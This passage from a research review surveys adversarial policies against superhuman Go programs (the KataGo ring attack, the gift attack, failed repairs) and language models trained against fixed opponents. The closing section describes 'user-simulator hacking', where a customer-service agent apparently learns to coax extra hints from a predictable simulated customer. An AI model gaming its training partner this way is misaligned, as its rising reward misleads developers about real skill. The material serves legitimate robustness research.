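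Extra search doesn't help the adversary in the same way. It did best with between 128 and 600 visits, and beyond 600 its results stayed flat or got slightly worse, so its success evidently doesn't come from out-calculating KataGo.

### An adversary that beginners can beat

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and the passing adversary by more than 250 points both times. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and was ranked as a novice.

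The adversary, KataGo and human beginners therefore form a cycle, so cycles don't only affect weak players.

The test was slightly unfair to the adversary because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, even though its opponent was a person. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed much, since the adversaries also did badly against some other versions of KataGo. For example, as the passing adversary trained against the strongest network, its win rate against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training fell to around 22%.

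The cyclic adversary similarly got worse against a very early version of KataGo while it improved against the strongest one. One would expect the reverse if the adversary were winning through skill. The team's expert thinks the early version survives by accident. When far ahead, it makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happen to save the group that the adversary is about to capture. A stronger player sees no need for those moves and plays elsewhere to gain points.

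### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues tried the cyclic adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted the replies KataGo would have made.

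A person can transfer the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, then the strongest program on the public server. In the game he lost, he also captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He beat the same program after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

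Pelrine builds a small group and gets the program to surround it, then surrounds the resulting ring and secures its capture before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Because he understood why the trap works, he could adapt it to Leela Zero's moves, while the adversary could only play as it had learned to against KataGo. Other players have since used the trap against ELF OpenGo, Fine Art and Sai.

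People can easily learn to exploit this weakness, and Go enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, so it might have been discovered sooner. But rings rarely occur in normal play. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, knew that Go programs sometimes misjudge them, but nobody knew that an opponent could create them reliably. The adversary found them without being told to look, because nothing else worked as well against this victim.

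### What the network gets wrong

David Wu's explanation is that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. It computes the state of a group by passing information from each point to its neighbours, layer by layer. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network may be unable to detect that it is counting the same points again. The ring would then appear to have many more liberties than it does, and so look very safe.

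The researchers looked for traces of this inside the network. They built pairs of positions that differed by only one or two changed or moved stones, which broke the ring without affecting who was ahead or which groups could survive. In two of these pairs, breaking the ring greatly changed the ratings of many KataGo versions. In the 26th of the network's roughly 40 layers, two or three of the 256 channels (sets of units that cover the whole board) also showed clear differences at almost every point. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken in both positions, these channels showed no unusual difference.

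The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one whose training included ring positions, so they are probably involved in the error. But the two networks also differ several layers earlier, so the error may start there, and none of these tests checks directly whether the network counts liberties twice. The evidence that rings cause the error is much stronger than the evidence that double-counting explains it. A problem with rings also fits the adversary's results on smaller boards, where it wins only if the board is at least 12 by 12, the smallest size on which it builds rings.

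### Best responses to AlphaZero

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo builds on. As in the KataGo attack, the exploiter's search drew the victim's replies from the victim's own network, without simulating the victim's search.

When the exploiter trained directly against AlphaZero with 800 visits, it won only about 20% of its games. Timbers and colleagues then started training at 1 visit and raised the number in stages to 800, which increased the win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Stopping after the first attempt would have made AlphaZero seem much safer than it was.

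They also tested a second version of AlphaZero that learned to estimate the winner differently. It beat the standard version in about 77% of their games, but it lost about 40% of its games to an exploiter trained without the gradual increase in visits, twice the standard version's rate. A developer who chose between them by their head-to-head results would have picked the one that was easier to exploit, at least by this method.

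The strength of Timbers and colleagues' victim is uncertain because this copy of AlphaZero had never played a human. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with players of known strength, and their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. The KataGo results are therefore clearer evidence that superhuman programs are exploitable. Wang and colleagues also examined how their adversaries won and showed that beginners could beat these adversaries, while Timbers and colleagues focused mainly on how often their exploiter won.

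Gleave and colleagues argue that the AlphaZero approach itself has a weakness, and they see strong evidence for this in the fact that two teams found different exploits in two programs. That seems reasonable for programs that learn Go through self-play and search, but less so for other games or training methods, because neither team's Go experiments covered them. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods developed for poker, or training against a whole population of opponents, might produce more robust players. KataGo's developers first tried something simpler. From December 2022, they started a small share of its self-play games from ring positions.

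## 2023 to 2026: Attempts to repair the Go programs

At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from ring positions, which the developers wrote by hand based on the adversary's strategy. They added more as Go players online found other kinds of ring, until the share reached a few tenths of a percent. They had already used handwritten positions to deal with the "flying dagger", a complicated opening that earlier Go programs misplayed.

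By May 2023, after the attempted repair, KataGo's newest network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to FAR AI. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against this network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Several of the same researchers then tested defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024): KataGo's own repair, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Go looked like an easy setting for defence because KataGo normally plays far better than people do, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program in a zero-sum game shouldn't need to sacrifice ordinary strength to be safe against the most dangerous opponent. A person who knows about the trap can also avoid it easily by capturing the small group inside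 the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

### Measuring a repair

Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness. A program is human-robust if it never loses through a blunder that a person of ordinary skill would have avoided. The second definition is about the cost of an attack. For a victim $\pi_v$ with a fixed amount of search, it is the least compute that produces an adversary with a given win rate:

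$$C_p(\pi_v)=\min_{\pi_\alpha}\big\{\text{compute to train }\pi_\alpha\;:\;\pi_\alpha\text{ beats }\pi_v\text{ in at least a share }1-p\text{ of games}\big\}.$$

For $p=0.5$, the compute required can't exceed the compute used to train the victim, because a copy of the victim would win half its games against it. The third definition is how quickly the victim's results improve when it searches more.

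Nobody can try every possible attack, so a successful one only puts an upper limit on $C_p$, and a failed one proves little.

### Training on ring positions

The original adversary never beat the defended KataGo, but after more training against it, the adversary won 92% of games. It used only a slight variant of its earlier strategy and 8% as much compute as the defence. The 92% presumably applies to a KataGo with limited search, since no ring-building adversary won more than 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

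| KataGo network | Adversary's method | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's compute as share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| 2022, before the repair | Ring | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
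| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10% of KataGo's compute, while Wang and colleagues had put it at 14%. The estimates for the adversary agree, so the difference lies in the estimate for KataGo.)

These percentages compare the compute used to train the adversary with all the compute used to train KataGo, most of which went into teaching it to play Go. They show that an attack takes much less compute than building a superhuman program, but not that it takes less than adding some ring positions to the program's training.

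More training on rings did not steadily make KataGo safer. In February 2024, its developer added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network to the training data. The next adversary built longer and larger rings, and did better against the May 2024 network than its predecessor had against the December one. It started from the adversary of May 2023 and needed only about 290 more days of training on a V100. An attacker who keeps old adversaries can evidently adapt them with fairly little compute.

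### Giving away two stones

The ring adversaries all started from earlier ring adversaries, so they were likely to find more rings. To look for a different weakness, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had settled on rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned a new attack, the "gift attack".

In this attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. But the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary arranges its stones so that it can then revive one of its dead groups. It is strange that KataGo allows the capture, because its network receives the moves that superko forbids as part of its input, and the exchange wouldn't benefit KataGo even without the rule.

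In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the research, David Wu wrote that the choice between versions of the superko rule almost never matters, and that in ordinary games the same shape is usually harmless because the moves come in a different order. He found that the network's predictions for these positions didn't vary with the superko rule. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from the many harmless cases.

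The blunder takes only two or three moves to play out, so search corrects it more easily than a ring that closes over many moves. Kellin Pelrine reproduced the gift attack by hand against KataGo without search. FAR AI notes that the attack requires more precision as KataGo searches further, so people find the attack hard to learn.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written ring positions cover only the cases developers think of, so Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary to find attacks automatically. They started with the undefended KataGo and the original ring adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or used up its compute budget.

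With 256 visits, each new victim soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained with, and it could also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. But it rarely reached 100%, even against such weak players.

The final adversary won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all earlier rounds, took 26% as much compute as the victim's. It still won by capturing rings, but the group inside each ring was now very small.

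Victims from three of the earlier rounds had seemed safer because the adversaries trained against them did fairly badly. The final adversary beat those victims too, even when the victims searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds would have thought the repair had worked.

An outside attacker would not have taken part in the earlier rounds of training, so the researchers trained two new adversaries against only the final victim. One started from the same early version that had led to the gift attack. It learned to build elongated rings while leaving many of its own stones one move from capture, and won 81% of games against the victim at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the victim's compute. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. The other started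 from the original ring adversary and won 91% at 512 visits, but also failed when the victim searched much more.

The first of these adversaries won over 60% of games at 256 visits after training for the equivalent of 500 days on a V100, less time than the original adversary had needed to exploit the undefended KataGo. Nine rounds of defence therefore had not slowed this attack at low search, though they made attacks at high search much harder. A plausible reason is that the network now recognises more ring positions as dangerous, so search that reaches one can correct the original mistake.

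The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both had 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo won 66% of games against the final defended network. In theory, defending against an adversary in a zero-sum game doesn't require giving up ordinary strength, but a network of limited size may still lose some when it plays 18% of its training games against a strange opponent.

### A different kind of network

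All the Go programs known to be vulnerable to the ring attack probably used convolutional networks, which pass information from each point on the board to its neighbours. David Wu had suspected that this might be the cause. A vision transformer might not have this problem, because it can relate any two parts of the board directly.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer of this kind from scratch through self-play. They estimated that with 32,768 visits it played at the level of a top human, and it won two of three games against professionals. With the same compute per move, it was weaker than a convolutional network.

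The transformer was still vulnerable to rings. An adapted version of the ring adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, and the original won 2.5% at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. These results largely rule out convolution as the only cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better.

The result is less informative about how much compute an attack needs, because the transformer had trained for the equivalent of only 563 days on a V100. The adversary had trained for 2,632 days in total, about 409 of them against the transformer.

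Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play. A program that only plays against itself may never have a reason to create large rings, so it doesn't learn to judge them. However, a later experiment suggests that the weakness doesn't require self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate a million games between strong human players. One of these, a convolutional network, lost 70.4% of 720 games to the original ring adversary when play started from positions that already contained a ring. Human games presumably also contain few large rings, so a shortage of examples may be the more general cause.

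In the same experiment, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers lost only 23.9% of these games, which gives some hope that better network designs could help. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and Tseng and colleagues had already shown that success against an old adversary doesn't predict success against a new one.

### Why each repair covers so little

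The victims in the nine-round experiment became good at beating a particular frozen adversary, as expected of any learner that trains with a frozen partner. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training defences against them. But the next adversary can change the ring slightly and win again.

These changes hardly matter to a person. The rings differ in size, location and the shape of the group inside, but the right response is still to capture the inner group in time. The networks seem to learn each variety more or less separately.

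In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, David Wu describes many varieties of ring. A ring can be large or small, and solidly or loosely connected. It may enclose enough empty points to count as an "eye", a space where the opponent can't normally play and which helps a group survive. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be in a race to capture another group outside it. Each combination can require different moves. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn them reasonably well. Little of that knowledge carries over to rings. An adversary usually stops at the first one or two weaknesses it finds, since it gains nothing by looking for more.

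In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of a rule of thumb that fails on rings. An eye is usually false, and so doesn't protect the group, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real, because the group connects all the way round. People also get this wrong at first, but they can usually grasp it after a few examples, while a network seems to need many examples of each combination.

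The repairs made attacks harder. With 65,536 visits, the December 2023 network lost 27% of its games to the best adversary trained against it, the final victim of the nine rounds lost 42%, and the May 2024 network lost 56%. The undefended KataGo had lost 72% even with 10 million visits. An attacker starting from scratch would also need about 3,700 days on a V100 to train the adversary that beat the May 2024 network, compared with 2,200 for the original adversary. But the defended programs still made losing moves that people of ordinary skill could avoid, so none was human-robust, and none became reliably safe by searching more.

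### Training against many opponents

If training against one adversary at a time prepares a program too narrowly, the program could train against many at once. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested this in two small games. They trained a main agent against $n$ opponents that were identical except for their random starting points. The opponents trained against a frozen main agent, then the main agent trained against all the frozen opponents, and the two phases repeated. Every opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent, so the whole process took $n+1$ times as much training as a single agent.

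They then froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it. In a version of the laser-tag game, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat an agent that had trained for 25 million steps in ordinary self-play. Training the agent against a population of 80 opponents took about 80 times as much compute, and the adversary then needed almost twice as many steps to beat it.

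Even that advantage was temporary, because adversaries that kept training for up to 50 million steps eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against the self-play agents, the adversaries' average score fell after about 20 million steps, apparently because their training was unstable. Some of the self-play agents had also been hard to beat from the start.

The result was more encouraging in the other game, in which two players move around a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the real target. Only the "defender" knows which, so the other player has to work it out from the defender's movements. Czempin and Gleave found no successful attack until they let the players send each other one of 50 signals that had no effect on the game. An ideal player would ignore the signals, but with them an adversary playing as the defender earned almost twice as much as a defender trained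 by self-play.

Training against two opponents largely stopped this attack. Adversaries then needed at least as many training steps as the victim to do better than its normal opponents, and even after twice as many steps their advantage was small. Populations of up to 16 gave no further protection. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this game has only a few basic strategies, while laser tag allows many more variations. If so, the population size Go would need depends on how many distinct weaknesses there are, and the variety of rings suggests there are many.

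Opponents that differ only in their random starting points may all learn similar strategies. League training, which DeepMind used in 2019 for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, gives agents different goals. Main agents train to do well against all opponents, while exploiters train to find weaknesses. Some exploiters train only against the current main agents, and others train against the whole league. Frozen copies of the exploiters then join the pool of opponents, so the main agents have to fix each weakness and keep it fixed.

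An exploiter that trains only against the current main agents is essentially an adversarial policy used by the defender. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of StarCraft II's human rankings, which is good evidence of its strength against people. That ranking doesn't measure how the finished program would do against a new adversary that could play millions of games against a frozen copy.

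The nine-round experiment with KataGo resembled a league with one exploiter, which started each round from where it had left off. The different results from different starting points suggest that several exploiters with separate histories would have found more attacks. The main obstacle is compute, most of which already went to finding attacks in that experiment. Tseng and colleagues recommend developing faster ways to find attacks and trying policy-space response oracles, the method of training against weighted mixtures of frozen policies. They also mention DeepNash, which approximates a Nash equilibrium and learned to play the board game Stratego.

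They also suggest updating the victim continually while the attacker is trying to learn its weaknesses, so that an exploit might stop working before the adversary has mastered it. A company could do this, or limit how many games each user can play, if its program is available only through its own servers. Neither measure protects a program like KataGo, which anyone can download and attack on their own computer.

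### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The KataGo training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and there were also transformer networks by August. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that the transformers make fewer misreads in complicated fights. This is not evidence that they are safe from rings, and the transformer of Tseng and colleagues was vulnerable to them.

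David Wu said in the podcast behind the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. He credits the examples added to its training. He still considers the underlying research problem unsolved, because some large ring with an unusual combination of features will probably fool the network.

A match in July 2026 shows roughly how strong KataGo ordinarily is. The Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo, given a small head start of two stones, beat it two games to one, according to Lantz's *Go Lives* (2026). In 2023, Pelrine, an amateur, had given a version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and beaten it with the ring trap.

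Nobody seems to have published an attack on the networks of 2025 and 2026. In the last strong test, from 2024, an adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The newer networks were trained on more rings and are generally stronger, so they may well be harder to beat. But the December 2023 network also handled the known attacks well, and researchers still beat it by training a new adversary against it.

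## 2025 to 2026: Language models trained against fixed opponents in games

The robots and the Go programs were specialised networks trained to win. From 2025, researchers also trained language models on small games, hoping to improve the models' general reasoning. Several teams compared self-play with training against a frozen opponent, which usually gave worse results. Exploitation explains only some of those results.

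### A fixed Gemini model as opponent

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with four billion parameters, on Kuhn poker, a three-card form of poker in which each player holds one card and can pass or bet a single chip. The model played both sides in self-play, while in the comparison runs it played against a frozen language model, either Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite or Mistral-Small-3.

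The model's win rate against the Gemini model rose from 0% at step 16 of training to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model always won between 50% and 53% of games against a slightly earlier version of itself. Liu and colleagues interpret this contrast as evidence of exploitation, but the win rates alone don't show it, because a model that is learning to play well also wins more often against a fixed opponent, and any player wins about half its games against a recent copy of itself, whether or not it is improving.

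A model trained by self-play on three games never played a Gemini model in training, yet its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. In another set of tests, it rose from 18% to 47%. The three win rates for the model trained against Gemini are all multiples of 12.5%, so each may come from as few as eight games.

Benchmarks outside the games are better evidence. Across eight of them, covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, the untrained model averaged 34.0. Self-play on Kuhn poker raised this to 43.4, while training against the Gemini model left it at 33.4 and training against Mistral lowered it to 29.6. Neither fixed opponent improved the final average, although Liu and colleagues describe the effect of a fixed opponent as an early gain that levels off. The Gemini-trained model improved from 47.2 to 55.5 on a general knowledge benchmark but fell from 42.4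 to 29.8 on one of the mathematics competitions.

So the model learned little from practicing against one fixed model that helped it elsewhere. This doesn't show how it beat its opponent. It may have found a habit peculiar to the Gemini model, or it may have only learned to play decent Kuhn poker. The most direct check would be to calculate the trained model's exploitability, which can be done exactly for a game this small.

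### Tic-tac-toe against a search program

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with opponents that were not language models. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe against a program that simulates 100 continuations before each move, and another on Kuhn poker against a Nash equilibrium policy. They then tested both on six games, including Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own.

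Scores in the table run from 0 (the worst result observed) to 100 (perfect play). Where there are two numbers, the first is for moving first and the second is for moving second.

| Test game | Tic-tac-toe, self-play | Tic-tac-toe, fixed opponent | Kuhn poker, self-play | Kuhn poker, fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 | 69.9 / 25.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2 / 3.4 | 63.2 / 28.8 | 79.0 / 22.5 | 76.2 / 15.6 |
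| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 | 27.6 / 12.7 | 0 / 0 |
| Leduc poker | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 | 63.9 / 62.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0 |

When trained against a fixed opponent, the tic-tac-toe model got better at tic-tac-toe but worse at Connect Four and both forms of Hanabi. In the two poker games, it did worse when moving first and better when moving second.

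The model's score of 88.0 at tic-tac-toe comes from games against the same opponent it trained against. Yuan and colleagues also tested the models against a stronger version of the program, which simulates 1,000 continuations. The next table shows the average result per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Model | Moving first, training partner | Moving first, stronger version | Moving second, training partner | Moving second, stronger version |
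|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.403 | −0.374 | −0.629 | −0.687 |
| Self-play | 0.506 | −0.278 | −0.358 | −0.379 |
| Fixed opponent | 0.760 | −0.378 | −0.161 | −0.162 |

Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play, so any average score above zero depends on the opponent's mistakes. When the model moved first, training against the fixed program nearly doubled its score against that program but did not improve its score against the stronger version. This is roughly what exploitation of a particular opponent would look like. Self-play improved both scores. When the model moved second, however, the improvement from training against the fixed program carried over completely to the stronger version, so the model seems to have learned a sound defence.

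Training against a fixed opponent did not harm this model's general reasoning either. The model averaged 65.9 on seven ordinary benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for the self-play model and 60.7 for the untrained one. One of the benchmarks has only 30 questions, so the ranking is uncertain, but these results don't repeat the pattern in *SPIRAL*.

### Why the poker model scored zero

The poker model's zeros, which look like the most dramatic failure of fixed-opponent training, can't have come from exploiting its partner, because an equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker has zero exploitability. The model also wasn't better at the game than the one trained by self-play.

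Yuan and colleagues call the failure "strategic mode collapse", but the unscaled results suggest that the model was forfeiting. It lost every test game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, moving first or second, against both the weaker and the stronger opponent. Even a player who makes random legal moves should occasionally draw at tic-tac-toe. In the experiment, a reply in the wrong format loses the game immediately, or ends it with no points in Hanabi. In Leduc poker, the model lost about one chip a game, the amount each player puts in at the start. It probably kept giving replies that only make sense in Kuhn poker, such as "pass", though only the transcripts could confirm this.

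The model kept its general abilities, solving 86.2% of problems on a standard mathematics benchmark, compared with 87.6% before training. Training on a single game can't fully explain the problem, because the self-play model also trained only on Kuhn poker and didn't have it.

The equilibrium partner may have made the collapse more likely by giving the model very little to learn from. Against this partner, all the moves used in equilibrium play earn the same reward on average, so differences in reward between them are mostly luck. The reward also included a bonus of up to 0.5 per turn for short replies. The model might therefore have learned mainly to answer briefly in one fixed form, but nobody has tested this.

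### A frozen author of questions

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) turned question answering into a game in which one language model plays two roles. As proposer, it starts from a known answer, searches a document collection and writes a question that leads to that answer. As solver, it gets only the question and has to find the answer by searching. The solver earns a point for each correct answer, and the proposer earns more when the solver fails.

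With the proposer frozen, the solver's reward climbed quickly to about 0.9 and stayed there, but its scores on two outside benchmarks rose and then fell. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average scores over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5 |
| Solver learns, proposer frozen | 44.2 |
| Proposer learns, solver frozen | 41.7 |
| Both learn | 49.5 |

The rise and fall of the outside score is a clearer warning sign than a high win rate, because the fall happens while the training score stays high. But a frozen proposer never sees the solver's replies, so the solver can't provoke it into mistakes and can only adapt to the kind of questions it writes. This is closer to ordinary overfitting than to what the Go adversaries did.

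When both roles learned, the solver's reward rose and later dipped slightly as the questions got harder, while its scores on outside benchmarks kept improving. Lu and colleagues credit the adapting opponent for the 49.5, but some of the gain may come from practising both roles, since both use the same network. Training only the proposer raised the score on one benchmark of fairly simple questions from 44.2 to 52.4, more than training only the solver did. But it lowered the score on a benchmark of harder questions from 51.2 to 32.0.

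A proposer that learns can also cheat by asking questions nobody can answer. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues keep a question only if the solver can answer it when given the documents the proposer found. However, some questions pass this check but are impossible to answer without those documents. For example, after finding five biographies, the proposer could ask who was born earliest. Adding four unrelated documents to the check made such questions less likely to pass and improved the results.

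### A fixed opponent that the learner never fully exploited

A card-game experiment with small networks helps distinguish exploitation from lack of practice. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents for a four-player game in which the first player to get rid of all 13 cards wins. One agent trained only against three copies of a rule-based program called Smart. The table gives win rates over 1,000 games against three copies of each test opponent, where 25% is an even result.

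| Training opponents | Against random play | Against a simple rule | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the agent | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Current and earlier copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent trained only against Smart did worst even against Smart. By definition, the best response to Smart wins at least as often as the self-play agent, which won 43.5% of the time, so training had not found that best response. Patwa suggests that games against a predictable opponent keep reaching the same few kinds of position, so the agent trains on too little of the game.

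The amount of training data may also matter. Every agent played the same number of games, but the self-play agent controlled all four seats and learned from every move. The agent facing Smart learned from only one seat, so it got roughly a quarter as many examples. Each method had only one training run, so the experiment can't separate these explanations, and a longer run against Smart might well have reversed the result.

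### Thirty fixed opponents instead of one

An experiment with a larger set of fixed opponents gave a more favourable result. Ananda Kumar (*ALPHA-KITTEN*, 2026) trained small networks to play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player loses by drawing the exploding card without holding a "defuse" card. The experiment used language models only as test opponents.

In the three training recipes compared here, each agent first learned to imitate a set of earlier agents, then played 1.25 million games against a pool of opponents. In the two most similar recipes, the pool started with 30 fixed opponents, including agents trained with five different algorithms, a rule-based program and a random player. A frozen copy of the learner joined the pool every 10,000 games, and these copies eventually outnumbered the original opponents. To counteract this, one recipe chose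 only from the original opponents at least 40% of the time, and they still made up nearly 60% of its games at the end of training.

| Recipe | Language models' score against it | Its win rate against random play | Its win rate against the rule-based program | Average place in playoff of 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 varied opponents, with minimum share | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| 30 varied opponents, no minimum | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
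| 26 opponents from one algorithm, no minimum | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

The minimum share halved the language models' success, but the agents still finished near the bottom of the playoff against other trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that playing varied fixed opponents prepares an agent for unfamiliar styles of play, while playing copies of itself prepares it for strong players with similar strategies, but says this explanation is untested.

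A simpler explanation is that agents trained with this recipe had more practice against weak players. The random player and the rule-based program were in the training pool, so only the two language models were new opponents, and both were poor at the game. One won half its games against random play and the other won 66%. The strongest move, which passes to the opponent all the turns a player owes and adds two more, made up only 0.6% and 3.7% of their attacks, compared with 31.9% for the trained agents. An agent that mostly plays its own copies spends much of its training on threats that these language models rarely make.

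Each recipe also had only one training run per update method, and the three agents with the minimum share are versions from a single run. The playoff ranking is limited too, because in 15% of the possible groups of three among the top 20 agents, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Still, the results show that an agent can be the best choice against one group of opponents and among the worst against another.

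### What variety adds

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner trained against one flawed player can profit by always making the same move, but training against a varied set of players can remove that reward. Suppose the learner meets three frozen players equally often. One chooses rock 40% of the time, one paper and one scissors, and each splits the remaining 60% evenly between the other two moves. Always playing paper earns 0.1 a game against the first, 0 against the second and −0.1 against the third, so it earns nothing on average, and neither does always playing rock or scissors. To profit from the players' flaws, the learner has to identify its opponent during the match, as Greenberg did in the tournament of hand-written bots.

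This depends on the flaws being different. If all three players favour rock, always playing paper is the best response to each of them, and adding more such players changes nothing. The simulated travellers of 2005, who never hung up, and the pool of cooks that all made onion soup had this problem. Likewise, using several simulated users would protect an assistant only against quirks that they don't share.

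A varied set also needs opponents strong enough to punish bad play. The 30 fixed opponents in Exploding Kittens were varied but mostly much weaker than the finished agents, which may be why the agents that practised most against them did poorly in the playoff. None of these experiments changed the number of fixed opponents while keeping their strength and the amount of practice constant. The closest test is still the kitchen experiment of 2021, in which four agents saved at three levels of skill made a better training pool than 32 experts.

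## 2026: Assistants trained against simulated users

In the board and card games, a language model that trained against one fixed opponent often learned little that helped it elsewhere, but it was rarely clear that it had exploited the opponent. The same uncertainty comes up when assistants train with simulated users. Two experiments from 2026 are useful here because each changed only the simulated user during training. One tested the resulting agents with a second simulator, and the other also tested them with people.

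### A customer who gives nearly the same answer every time

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on automatically generated tasks. Each task has a database, a set of company rules and a simulated customer, whose messages come from the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent talks to the customer and uses software tools to change the database, for instance to book a flight. A program compares the final database with the correct one, ignoring details such as timestamps. During training, the agent also earns partial credit for each change that brings the database closer to the target, and loses points when it attempts something the rules forbid.

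To study what they call "user-simulator hacking", Zeng and colleagues trained one agent with the simulated customer at a temperature of 0.1 and another at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature sets how random a language model's output is. The model gives every possible next word (or piece of a word) a score $z_i$, and chooses it with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} ,$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only two words are plausible, and at a temperature of 1.0 they have probabilities of 60% and 40%. At 0.1, the first word's probability rises to about 98%. A customer at this temperature says nearly the same thing whenever a conversation reaches the same point, so the agent faces an almost deterministic partner.

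The researchers tested both agents on τ²-Bench, first with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and then with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with. The low-temperature agent received more reward in training and improved faster. With GPT-4.1, however, its score on retail tasks peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, while its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 did not. The high-temperature agent received less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 stayed level or rose, and it eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

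The higher training reward is weak evidence of exploitation, because a predictable customer is easier to serve even for an agent that has found no trick. The later fall is more informative, because the agent became worse during training at serving the customer played by GPT-4.1, while its results with DeepSeek-V3.2 did not fall.

A program checked the database, so the agent could not gain by impressing a judge, and any exploit must have worked through the simulated customer's replies. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to phrase its messages in ways that drew extra hints or more favourable answers. The customer could reveal only so much, because its instructions contained its goals but no tool names or internal record numbers.

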